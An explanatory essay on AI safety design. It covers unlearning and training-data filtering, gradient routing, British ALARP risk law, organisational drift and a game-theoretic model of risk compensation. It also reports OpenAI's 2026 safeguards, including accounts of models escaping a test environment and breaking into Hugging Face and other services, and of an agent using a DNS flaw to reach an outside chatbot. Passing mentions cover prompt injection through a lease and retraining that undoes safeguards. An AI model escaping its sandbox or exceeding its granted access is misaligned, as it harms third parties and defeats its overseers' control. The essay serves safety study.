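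The similarity is very weak evidence about architecture. Tesla's figure is for software supervised by a human driver who can take over, while Waymo's cars had nobody at the wheel. If supervising drivers prevented nine out of ten collisions that Tesla's software would otherwise have caused, the software alone would have a major collision about every 500,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver. Nobody outside the company can work out the true proportion from the published totals.

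Waymo and Tesla also count different kinds of crash and compare them with different groups of drivers. Waymo adjusts its comparison for the areas where it operates, while Tesla's national average includes many older cars. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, but Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so even a perfect comparison of the two fleets would reflect differences in sensors and maps as well as architecture. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require using the same cars, sensors, roads and training data and changing only the software design.

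Waymo's research model EMMA comes closer to such a test. In 2024, Waymo researchers trained this single model to detect objects, map roads and plan a path. Training on all three tasks together improved its results on each, as Sutton's argument would predict. But EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time, could not use lidar or radar, and required a lot of computing. The tests used recorded data, so they could not measure crashes.

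Whether a self-driving car is built end-to-end matters less for Drexler's safety argument than it does for engineers. An end-to-end car is still a bounded service if it can only drive, its software stays fixed between releases, and its passenger chooses the destination.

### Drexler's forecast and today's general models

Drexler correctly predicted much of how the AI industry would work. Companies still develop AI centrally, release fixed versions and use data from many users to improve later ones. They also use AI to automate more and more of AI development. Most customers buy help with particular tasks, not an independent agent with plans of its own.

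Drexler was less accurate about the systems that would provide this help, which he expected developers to build by combining specialised components into broader products. Instead, a single general model can translate a lease, forecast sales and write a bakery's website, and developers run several copies as a team for large jobs. Drexler later wrote that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought. His claim that such agents would offer no compelling value now looks too strong, although most agents still work on tasks that people set.

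This difference matters for safety because a service's lack of other abilities used to help keep it within its role. A translation program from 2019 could not empty a bank account, whatever text it was given. A general model working as a translator may be able to if someone connects it to the bank, and a malicious sentence in the lease may cause it to try. Other software has to keep the model in its narrow role by enforcing permissions and interfaces. Even when these controls work, the model keeps everything it learned in training, including knowledge that no translator needs.

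## Leaving out or cutting out dangerous knowledge

Nobody can trick a translation model into revealing something it never learned. Chemical engineers have applied the same idea to factories since the 1970s. In 1974, an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, that processed large quantities of a hot, flammable liquid under pressure. In the 1978 paper "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that designers should remove such hazards where possible instead of adding devices to control them.

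### Inherently safer design

Kletz's approach, now known as inherently safer design, has four main methods:

- Minimise: keep less of the dangerous material on site, for example by working in smaller batches.
- Substitute: use a less dangerous material, such as a detergent instead of a flammable solvent.
- Moderate: use the material in a less dangerous form, such as a cold liquid instead of a gas at high pressure.
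- Simplify: design the problem out, so that the plant needs fewer protective devices and complicated procedures.

Keeping a flammable solvent out of a building means it can't catch fire there, even if a relief valve sticks or an operator misses an alarm. However, a safer material may work less well, and a diluted one may need bigger equipment. Changes are cheapest early in the design of a plant, because changing a settled design can mean replacing much of it.

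Inherently safer design can also move a risk elsewhere. Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of a toxic liquid a month and replaces its single monthly delivery with ten deliveries of 10 tonnes, so that it never stores more than 10 tonnes. The worst possible leak at the plant is now a tenth as large. But if each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spilling its load, the chance that people along the route face a spill in a given year rises from about 0.12% to 1.2%, although the average amount spilled per year stays the same.

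### Measuring what a model has lost

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

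Researchers who want to remove a subject from a model, such as virology, measure the model's loss on that subject and its loss on everything it should still handle well. A design is better when the first loss is higher and the second is lower. The frontier of best trade-offs between the two shows how much wanted knowledge a developer has to give up to remove a given amount of targeted knowledge.

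Some studies convert losses into equivalent training compute, which is easier to interpret. A model with a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. The ratio rarely gets close to zero, because a model that has learned English from other sources can predict many of the words in a virology paper. Loss and the compute ratio are both only proxies for safety. A model that predicts virology papers badly is probably less useful for a dangerous project, but nobody has worked out how much less.

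### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the documents that contain it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. They used relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous information.

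The filter had two stages. The first searched documents for words on a list and let about 92% of them through without further checks. A small classifier then judged the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8–9% of all documents.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On the hardest version of the biological threat test, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues adapted this test because a model could score 46% on the original by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing.

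Safeguards added after training suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, until somebody retrained the model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

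O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run of retraining on that many tokens would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the main obstacle may be finding suitable text, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This is a good reply only where the missing knowledge is scarce or secret, rather than available in public databases.

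Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, because an article about farming might contain a single sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and varied the strictness of the filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering produced a lower loss on biology than document filtering did for the same loss on medicine, across the whole range tested.

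The difference was large in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

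Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that has never seen a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse, by training their models to refuse medical questions. The best token-filtered model refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. It may be fairly easy for a model to distinguish a subject it was trained on from one it wasn't, but the token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling two branches of medicine apart.

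Filtering seems less suited to changing a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model that has seen few examples of it may be worse at avoiding it.

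### Training knowledge into weights that can be deleted

A vaccine laboratory may need the knowledge that a public chatbot should lack. With filtering, the developer has to train a separate model for each. Alternatively, the developer can train one model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a known set of weights, which can then be deleted.

For each passage of text, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the loss. Training normally uses these gradients to update every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that multiplies the gradients by numbers the developer chooses for each passage. A 1 lets the update through and a 0 blocks it, so the developer can decide which text changes which part of the network.

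Their first attempt to remove knowledge from a language model used a small one, with 28 million weights, and a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the collection. The method had three steps:

1. Expand. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers of the network.
2. Route. They trained the whole network on all the stories. On selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons did most of the learning. Other stories updated the network as usual.
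3. Ablate. They deleted the extra neurons, then trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The finished model was worse at forest stories but also somewhat worse at other stories, and this side effect grew with the amount of routed text. The researchers then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. At first, deleting the neurons harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as on virology. After a short repair and a small test of relearning, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This means the probability the model gave to the correct token was typically about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on ordinary text.

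Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also distorted updates the researchers wanted to keep. The new version calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. They tested it on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove.

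| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Removable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Updated | Not updated |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the removable ones | Not updated | Updated |

The training in the last row gives the model practice at working without the removable weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero and left the others unchanged. The removable part consisted of one of each layer's 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons.

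Shilov and colleagues compared the model, which had 254 million weights, with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on general subjects, the model with removable weights had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model.

That comparison uses filtered models at earlier stages of training. Among the finished models, none of the three dominates the others. The filtered models were slightly better on general subjects than an ordinary model, because they had used the same amount of computing on fewer subjects. The model with removable weights was slightly worse than the ordinary one on general subjects, but lost more biology than either filtered model. It did dominate the strict filter on the neighbouring subjects, because it kept more medicine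 and chemistry while losing more biology.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They trained a model with 800 million weights and four small removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be turned on or off, so a single training run provides 16 combinations. This applies the principle of least privilege to knowledge, since a hospital could use the virology module without the one for nuclear physics.

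Training on text about one of the four subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated the shared weights about half the time. Raising that proportion improves the model's knowledge of the subject but leaves more of that knowledge behind after the module is deleted, so this setting controls the trade-off between performance and safety. At the chosen setting, one model nearly matched five separately filtered models, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it lost.

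The next table compares the size of the experiments and what each method adds to the computing needed.

| Study | Target knowledge | Largest model (weights) | Additional computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | Less than 1% of training, for the filter |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | A small fraction of training, for the filter |
| Cloud and colleagues | Virology | 0.7 billion | A short repair after deletion |
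| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 5–6% more training for the same general performance |
| Roland and colleagues | Four subjects | 5 billion | None in training, but slightly more to run the model |

Filtering takes less compute when a developer needs only one version of a model. Removable weights become attractive when several groups of users need different knowledge, because each filtered model requires its own training run.

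### Documents with missing or wrong labels

All of these methods rely on labels, and nobody can check billions of documents by hand. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. A less strict filter would keep more harmless text but miss more of the dangerous material.

Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by deliberately reversing some of their labels. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even small increases in that rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier because it removes nearly all the target text, along with some of the rest. Large models can learn the desired subjects from what remains, but they do somewhat worse than with a more accurate filter.

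Removable weights work better than filtering when some labels are missing. Suppose 80% of virology papers are labelled and used to train the virology module. The module soon becomes good at predicting virology, including the unlabelled papers, so those papers produce smaller errors and the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their forest experiment, filtering was the most resistant to relearning when every story had a label, but gradient routing removed more whenever some labels were missing.

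Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training a model on English and Spanish stories and then removing its Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the permanent weights. A filter would have left all of the unlabelled Spanish in the training data. The method made the model's English slightly worse. In a run where only 1% of the Spanish had no label, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

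Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage on realistic text. With half of the labels missing, their model had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They caution that nobody has confirmed absorption as the cause. These tests also left out labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in unusual languages or formats. Absorption may work less well if the missed documents have little in common with the labelled ones.

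### What happens in larger models

Filtering became more effective as models grew in all three studies that tested this. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Roland and colleagues found it in models of up to 5 billion, and their removable modules also became more effective as models grew. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. Roland and colleagues suspect that a larger model gains more from specialised documents and so loses more without them. They trained their two largest models only once each, and the 5-billion model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to its settings.

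Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. On one test with non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as ordinary models did. With viral proteins, they improved only 36% as much, with an error range of 13% to 60%.

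However, retraining restored the lost performance in models of every size, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest. The cost rose with size, so it could become an obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sensitive data.

The trend could also reverse. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so filters would have to become more accurate. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses. But they argue that such a model would probably have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give a separate monitor more text in which to notice the problem.

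Testing this is difficult because each data point requires training a model from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing on models with up to 32 billion weights, but those models had already been trained, and the method targeted behaviours rather than knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

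### Overlapping knowledge

Useful and dangerous knowledge often come from the same documents. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that the two kinds share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so neither keyword lists nor crude deletion can separate them. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker in front of them. In Kletz's terms, this keeps the hazard on site and relies on a device to control it.

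Cloud and colleagues agree that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another. They claim only that gradient routing could offer a better trade-off than a filter, because it can target a narrower set of abilities. The Wikipedia results partly support this, since strict filtering removed more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. But removing an encyclopedia's biology articles is easier than separating vaccine research from weapons research. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

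### Working out or looking up what is missing

A capable model may be able to reconstruct facts that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. A filter that removed every mention of Paris would have let all of that training data through.

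Inferring a city from its distances to other cities is much easier than working out a laboratory procedure, which may depend on experience that nobody has written down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had low scores, which shows that models of that size did not reconstruct the missing biology, but a model that reasons better might.

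*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model is not enough because a user can supply it again in a prompt, so developers still need content filters. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed part of this with 1,000 questions about biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data answered well when given the paper's abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models with deleted weights.

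O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where a model might combine and explain many papers the user would not understand. Their test does not settle the matter, because they designed the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. The models showed that they could find an answer, but not that they could use unfamiliar knowledge.

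They also combined filtering with circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. This made the models much worse at answering the questions, even when given the abstract. The two safeguards have different weaknesses, since circuit breaking is easy to undo by retraining and filtering is not. However, the combination still failed some tests.

A model's ability to use supplied documents can even be an advantage if the model stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else. Rathi and Radford similarly propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. In both arrangements the dangerous knowledge still exists, so the developer has to protect the database or the complete model from theft and decide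 whom to trust.

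## How organisations choose between performance and safety

A developer who filters virology out of a public model must decide how strict the filter should be. Measuring how much capability the model has lost cannot settle this, because the performance-safety frontier only shows which trade-offs are available. Hazardous industries have rules for choosing among them, but deadlines, workloads and competitors can gradually move an organisation away from its choice.

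### The British test of gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but sets no maximum accident rate for most workplaces. The legal meaning of this phrase comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the judgment in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

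An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would let an employer refuse a safety measure as soon as it cost more than the harm it prevented. Under the British test, the employer may refuse only if

cost / benefit > F,

where F is a disproportion factor, usually well above 1. Guidance from HSE cites a ruling that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, so F rises with the danger.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The table shows the value of eliminating that risk, in 2003 prices.

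| Harm from one explosion | Number of people | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total benefit is small because the explosion is so unlikely. HSE considers a factor above 10 improbable even for such a serious accident, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. If a new cooling system would eliminate the risk for £50,000, which is 5.4 times the benefit, the company could refuse it only by justifying a lower factor. It could probably refuse a £200,000 system, which costs more than 21 times the benefit.

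Even the second answer depends on the estimated explosion rate. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000, the upper limit would be about £280,000 and the company would have to buy the £200,000 system too.

HSE doesn't let a company use this calculation to justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. A company also can't use it to avoid established good practice, unless the alternative is at least as effective. The British approach therefore sets a fixed limit on risk and weights the calculation in favour of safety.

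Lost production counts as a cost, so the same arithmetic applies to the invented office agents B and D. Over 1,000 tasks, switching from B to D loses 200 completed tasks worth 10 euros each (2,000 euros) and prevents 30 violations costing 50 euros each (1,500 euros). B is the better choice in an ordinary comparison, but D is better with any disproportion factor above 1.33. The British duty concerns health and safety, so it wouldn't cover a misdirected calendar invitation, but a company could adopt the same test voluntarily.

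### Drift towards an accident

An organisation can choose a safe design and then slowly stop operating it safely. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation's daily work as a point that moves within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both kinds of change tend to move the work towards the accident boundary.

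People notice quickly when an organisation nears its financial or workload limits, because the accounts get worse or the staff get tired, but they may have no warning before an accident. Layers of defence can make this problem worse, because someone who skips a check sees no bad result as long as the other layers work.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a week and one payment in 10,000 is seriously wrong. Staff review every payment and catch 90% of the bad ones, so a bad payment gets through about once in 100 weeks. To save time, the team then reviews only half the payments. Bad payments now get through about once in 18 weeks, but the first four weeks still have an 80% chance of passing without one. The team may conclude that the change was harmless and cut reviews again.

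One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, schedule, cargo and crew. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, and nobody saw how the decisions combined.

Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for greater care would work for long, because the pressures that cause the drift don't stop. He preferred to make the boundary visible and to let people practise coping near it. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. An AI team could put known bad payments into the review queue and track how many the reviewers catch.

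Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, looked at the individual decisions behind such drift in *The ETTO Principle* (2009). ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have enough time and information to be as thorough as they would like, so they rely on rules of thumb such as "it looks fine" or "somebody else will check it later". Hollnagel stressed that these shortcuts usually work and that organisations depend on them. After an accident, investigators may blame a shortcut that the people involved had used successfully hundreds of times.

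Shortcuts become more dangerous when people rely on one another's thoroughness. Suppose a programmer and a reviewer each catch 90% of faults when working carefully, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 1% of faults. If each assumes the other will be careful, and so catches only 50%, they miss 25%.

Both theories explain accidents better than they predict them. Neither gives a way to calculate where the accident boundary lies. Almost any accident can look like drift in hindsight, because investigators seldom study similar organisations that took the same shortcuts and had no accident. The theories still give a good reason to measure what an organisation does, such as the share of payments it actually reviews, as well as what its rules require.

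### How competition can cancel out a safety discovery

Some of the cost pressure in Rasmussen's model comes from competitors. A company that accepts a safety tax, whether in performance, money or time, may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a public hospital may be able to accept one without losing its patients.

Robert Trager and colleagues modelled how companies choose between safety and performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web tool. Each company chooses a point on a frontier between the two. A riskier system performs better as long as it avoids a disaster, so taking risks can help a company beat its rivals.

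Modeling Cooperation introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems in use are as dangerous as before. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. This usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts or bicycle helmets, but when companies compete, it can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement.

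The simplest case is

risk = k × performance.

Suppose k is 0.002 and every company's system has a performance of 50, so the risk of a disaster is 10%. A discovery then halves k. If the companies keep performance at 50, the risk falls to 5%. If they double it to 100, the risk is still 10%. If they can raise it only to 75, the risk is 7.5%.

Explaining why companies would raise performance requires payoffs. The following is a much simplified game with invented numbers. Two companies choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and company 1 wins the market with probability q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). The winner deploys its system, which causes a disaster with probability k times its performance. Winning without a disaster is worth 100. A disaster costs each company 350, whichever of them caused it. Company 1 can therefore expect

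U₁ = 100 × q₁(1 − kp₁) − 350 × (q₁kp₁ + q₂kp₂).

The game is in equilibrium when neither company can do better by changing its own performance. If V is the value of winning and D is the loss from a disaster, the equilibrium risk is

kp = V / (3V + 2D),

which is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so halving k leaves the risk unchanged and doubles performance.

| Situation | Performance of each company | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each |
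|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 50 | 10% | 10 |
| After it, if both companies hold back | 50 | 5% | 30 |
| After it, with no limit on performance | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After it, if performance cannot exceed 75 | 75 | 7.5% | 20 |

Both companies would be best off if they both held back at 50 after the discovery. But if one holds back, the other can increase its payoff from 30 to almost 33 by moving to 75. The first company then has a reason to follow, and the two continue upwards until they have used up the whole improvement in safety.

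### The assumptions behind the result

The discovery in this game reduces risk by the same proportion at every level of performance, and only relative performance decides who wins. Doubling both companies' performance therefore gives neither an advantage and returns the risk to its original level. If the discovery helped only systems with a performance of 50 or less, moving above 50 would bring back the old risk, so both companies would stay at 50 and the risk would fall to 5%.

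The companies also need room to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation calls the level at which further gains become prohibitively expensive the performance boundary. Suppose the companies lose only the prize in a disaster, and the boundary is at 75. They would like to go much higher, so they are already at 75 before the discovery, with a risk of 15%. Halving k then reduces the risk to 7.5%, because they cannot use the improvement to raise performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. It adds that the research might also push the boundary outwards, in which case some risk compensation would return.

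The equilibrium risk also depends on how much each company would lose in a disaster. If each stood to lose 850 instead of 350, the equilibrium risk would be 5% whatever the value of k. Legal liability can therefore reduce the risk where a technical discovery can't, by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause to others. Requiring companies to publish a safety policy has this effect only if breaking the policy leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

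A safety discovery could even increase the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions about how the discovery works and how performance decides the winner. The more general result, that companies will trade some of a safety improvement for performance, requires much weaker assumptions. It doesn't require competition, since a company without rivals may also prefer a more powerful product at the old level of risk. But nobody has estimated quantities such as V and D for real AI companies, so the model can't predict how much of the improvement they would trade away.

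Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a more hopeful conclusion about competition between states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that a race to build AI far more capable than humans would be so dangerous to the racing states that each should prefer that both hold back. In this situation, which they called a trust dilemma, a state would race mainly because it feared that the other was racing.

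The invented game can produce either situation. Suppose that after the discovery each company can choose only 50 or 75. The table shows one company's payoff for two possible losses from a disaster.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if a disaster costs 350 | Payoff if a disaster costs 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 75 | 50 | 32.75 | 16.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 75 | 15.25 | −1 |

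When a disaster costs 350, a company does better at 75 whatever its rival does. Knowing that the rival is holding back won't stop it from moving to 75, so an agreement would need a penalty for breaking it. When a disaster costs 600, a company does better at 75 only if its rival moves there too, so reliable inspections might be enough. Developers' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is therefore affect both how much risk they take and which kind of agreement could work.

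### Whether safety makes agents more useful

The competition model treats safety as something a company gives up to gain performance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, by contrast, treats safety and usefulness as complements, because companies give more work to agents they can control. A simple way to express this is

usable performance = success rate × share of the work that people give the agent.

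If an unrestricted agent completes 90% of its tasks but receives only 20% of the work, it completes 18% of the total. If a restricted agent completes 75% of its tasks and receives 60% of the work, it completes 45%. A test would measure a safety tax of 15 percentage points, but the restricted agent completes 27 percentage points more of the customer's total work. Hollnagel similarly wrote that thoroughness now can make efficiency possible later.

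The argument depends on whether customers can recognise a safer agent. If two suppliers both report no successful attacks in a small test, customers may choose the faster or cheaper product. It also depends on who suffers the harm. A bank has a stronger reason to avoid an agent that loses the bank's own money than one that sends spam to strangers.

Even when the argument is right, risk compensation can occur. Suppose customers in the invented game give a system less work as its risk rises, and none once the risk reaches 10%. Each company's competitive strength is then its performance multiplied by (1 − risk/10%). The equilibrium risk falls from 10% to about 3.9%, so demand for safety makes a large difference. But a discovery that halves k still leaves the risk at 3.9%, because both companies again use it to increase performance.

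An experiment could measure how strong each effect is among customers. A supplier could give a better safety monitor to a random half of 200 companies that use the same agent, then follow all of them for six months. If safety and usefulness are complements, the companies with the monitor are likely to give the agent more work while its violation rate stays lower. If risk compensation dominates, they are likely to widen the agent's permissions or drop human approvals until the violation rate returns to its old level. A supplier could also let customers choose their own protection level, as F-16 pilots can, and record their choices.

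The experiment would need to count total violations as well as the violation rate. Suppose a company's agent did 10,000 tasks with a 4% violation rate before the company added the monitor, and now does 30,000 with a 2% rate. The agent is safer per task and far more useful, but violations have risen from 400 to 600.

The competition model is harder to test, because there are only a few developers and nobody can assign them policies at random. The most useful evidence would come from a safety method that several developers adopted at about the same time. Researchers could compare the violation rates of systems released before and after the adoption, and check whether the developers had also given the newer systems more autonomy. They could also examine whether a developer that delayed a release lost customers permanently, which would support the model, or gained cautious customers.

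### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI gave up substantial research time and computing for safety in 2026. In July, its models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have a critical level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI had already committed to pausing development at that point in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks.

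| Measure | What OpenAI restricted | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | No separate figure |
| Tighter research security | Access to the internet and to other internal systems | "Great cost and delays", but no total |
| Wider monitoring | Models using tools in training and tests | About 20% of the computing it monitors |
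| September pause | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October | No figure |
| Shelved release | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | A more capable model withheld from customers |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the monitoring figure and notes that it varies widely between types of work. With a fixed computing budget, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of monitored work by about 17%. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, but neither stopped all research. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the August pause ended.

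The September pause followed another, smaller escape. An agent in training was working on a search task when it used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under the rules announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity in the most serious cases if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the response was slower than intended, an example of the gap between rules and practice that Rasmussen and Hollnagel described.

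In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting safeguards. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Agents learning to search presumably have to practise on stored pages, which may prepare them less well for the real web. OpenAI has not published a measurement of this effect.

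OpenAI built a central system that can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system itself goes down. This fail-safe default means that a fault in the safety system can interrupt legitimate research. The system works at the level of the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. However, it can't shorten a long investigation that comes before the decision to intervene.

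OpenAI changes its restrictions as a model gets closer to release. During research, it relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. It accepts weaker isolation in exchange for useful work and evidence of how the model behaves.

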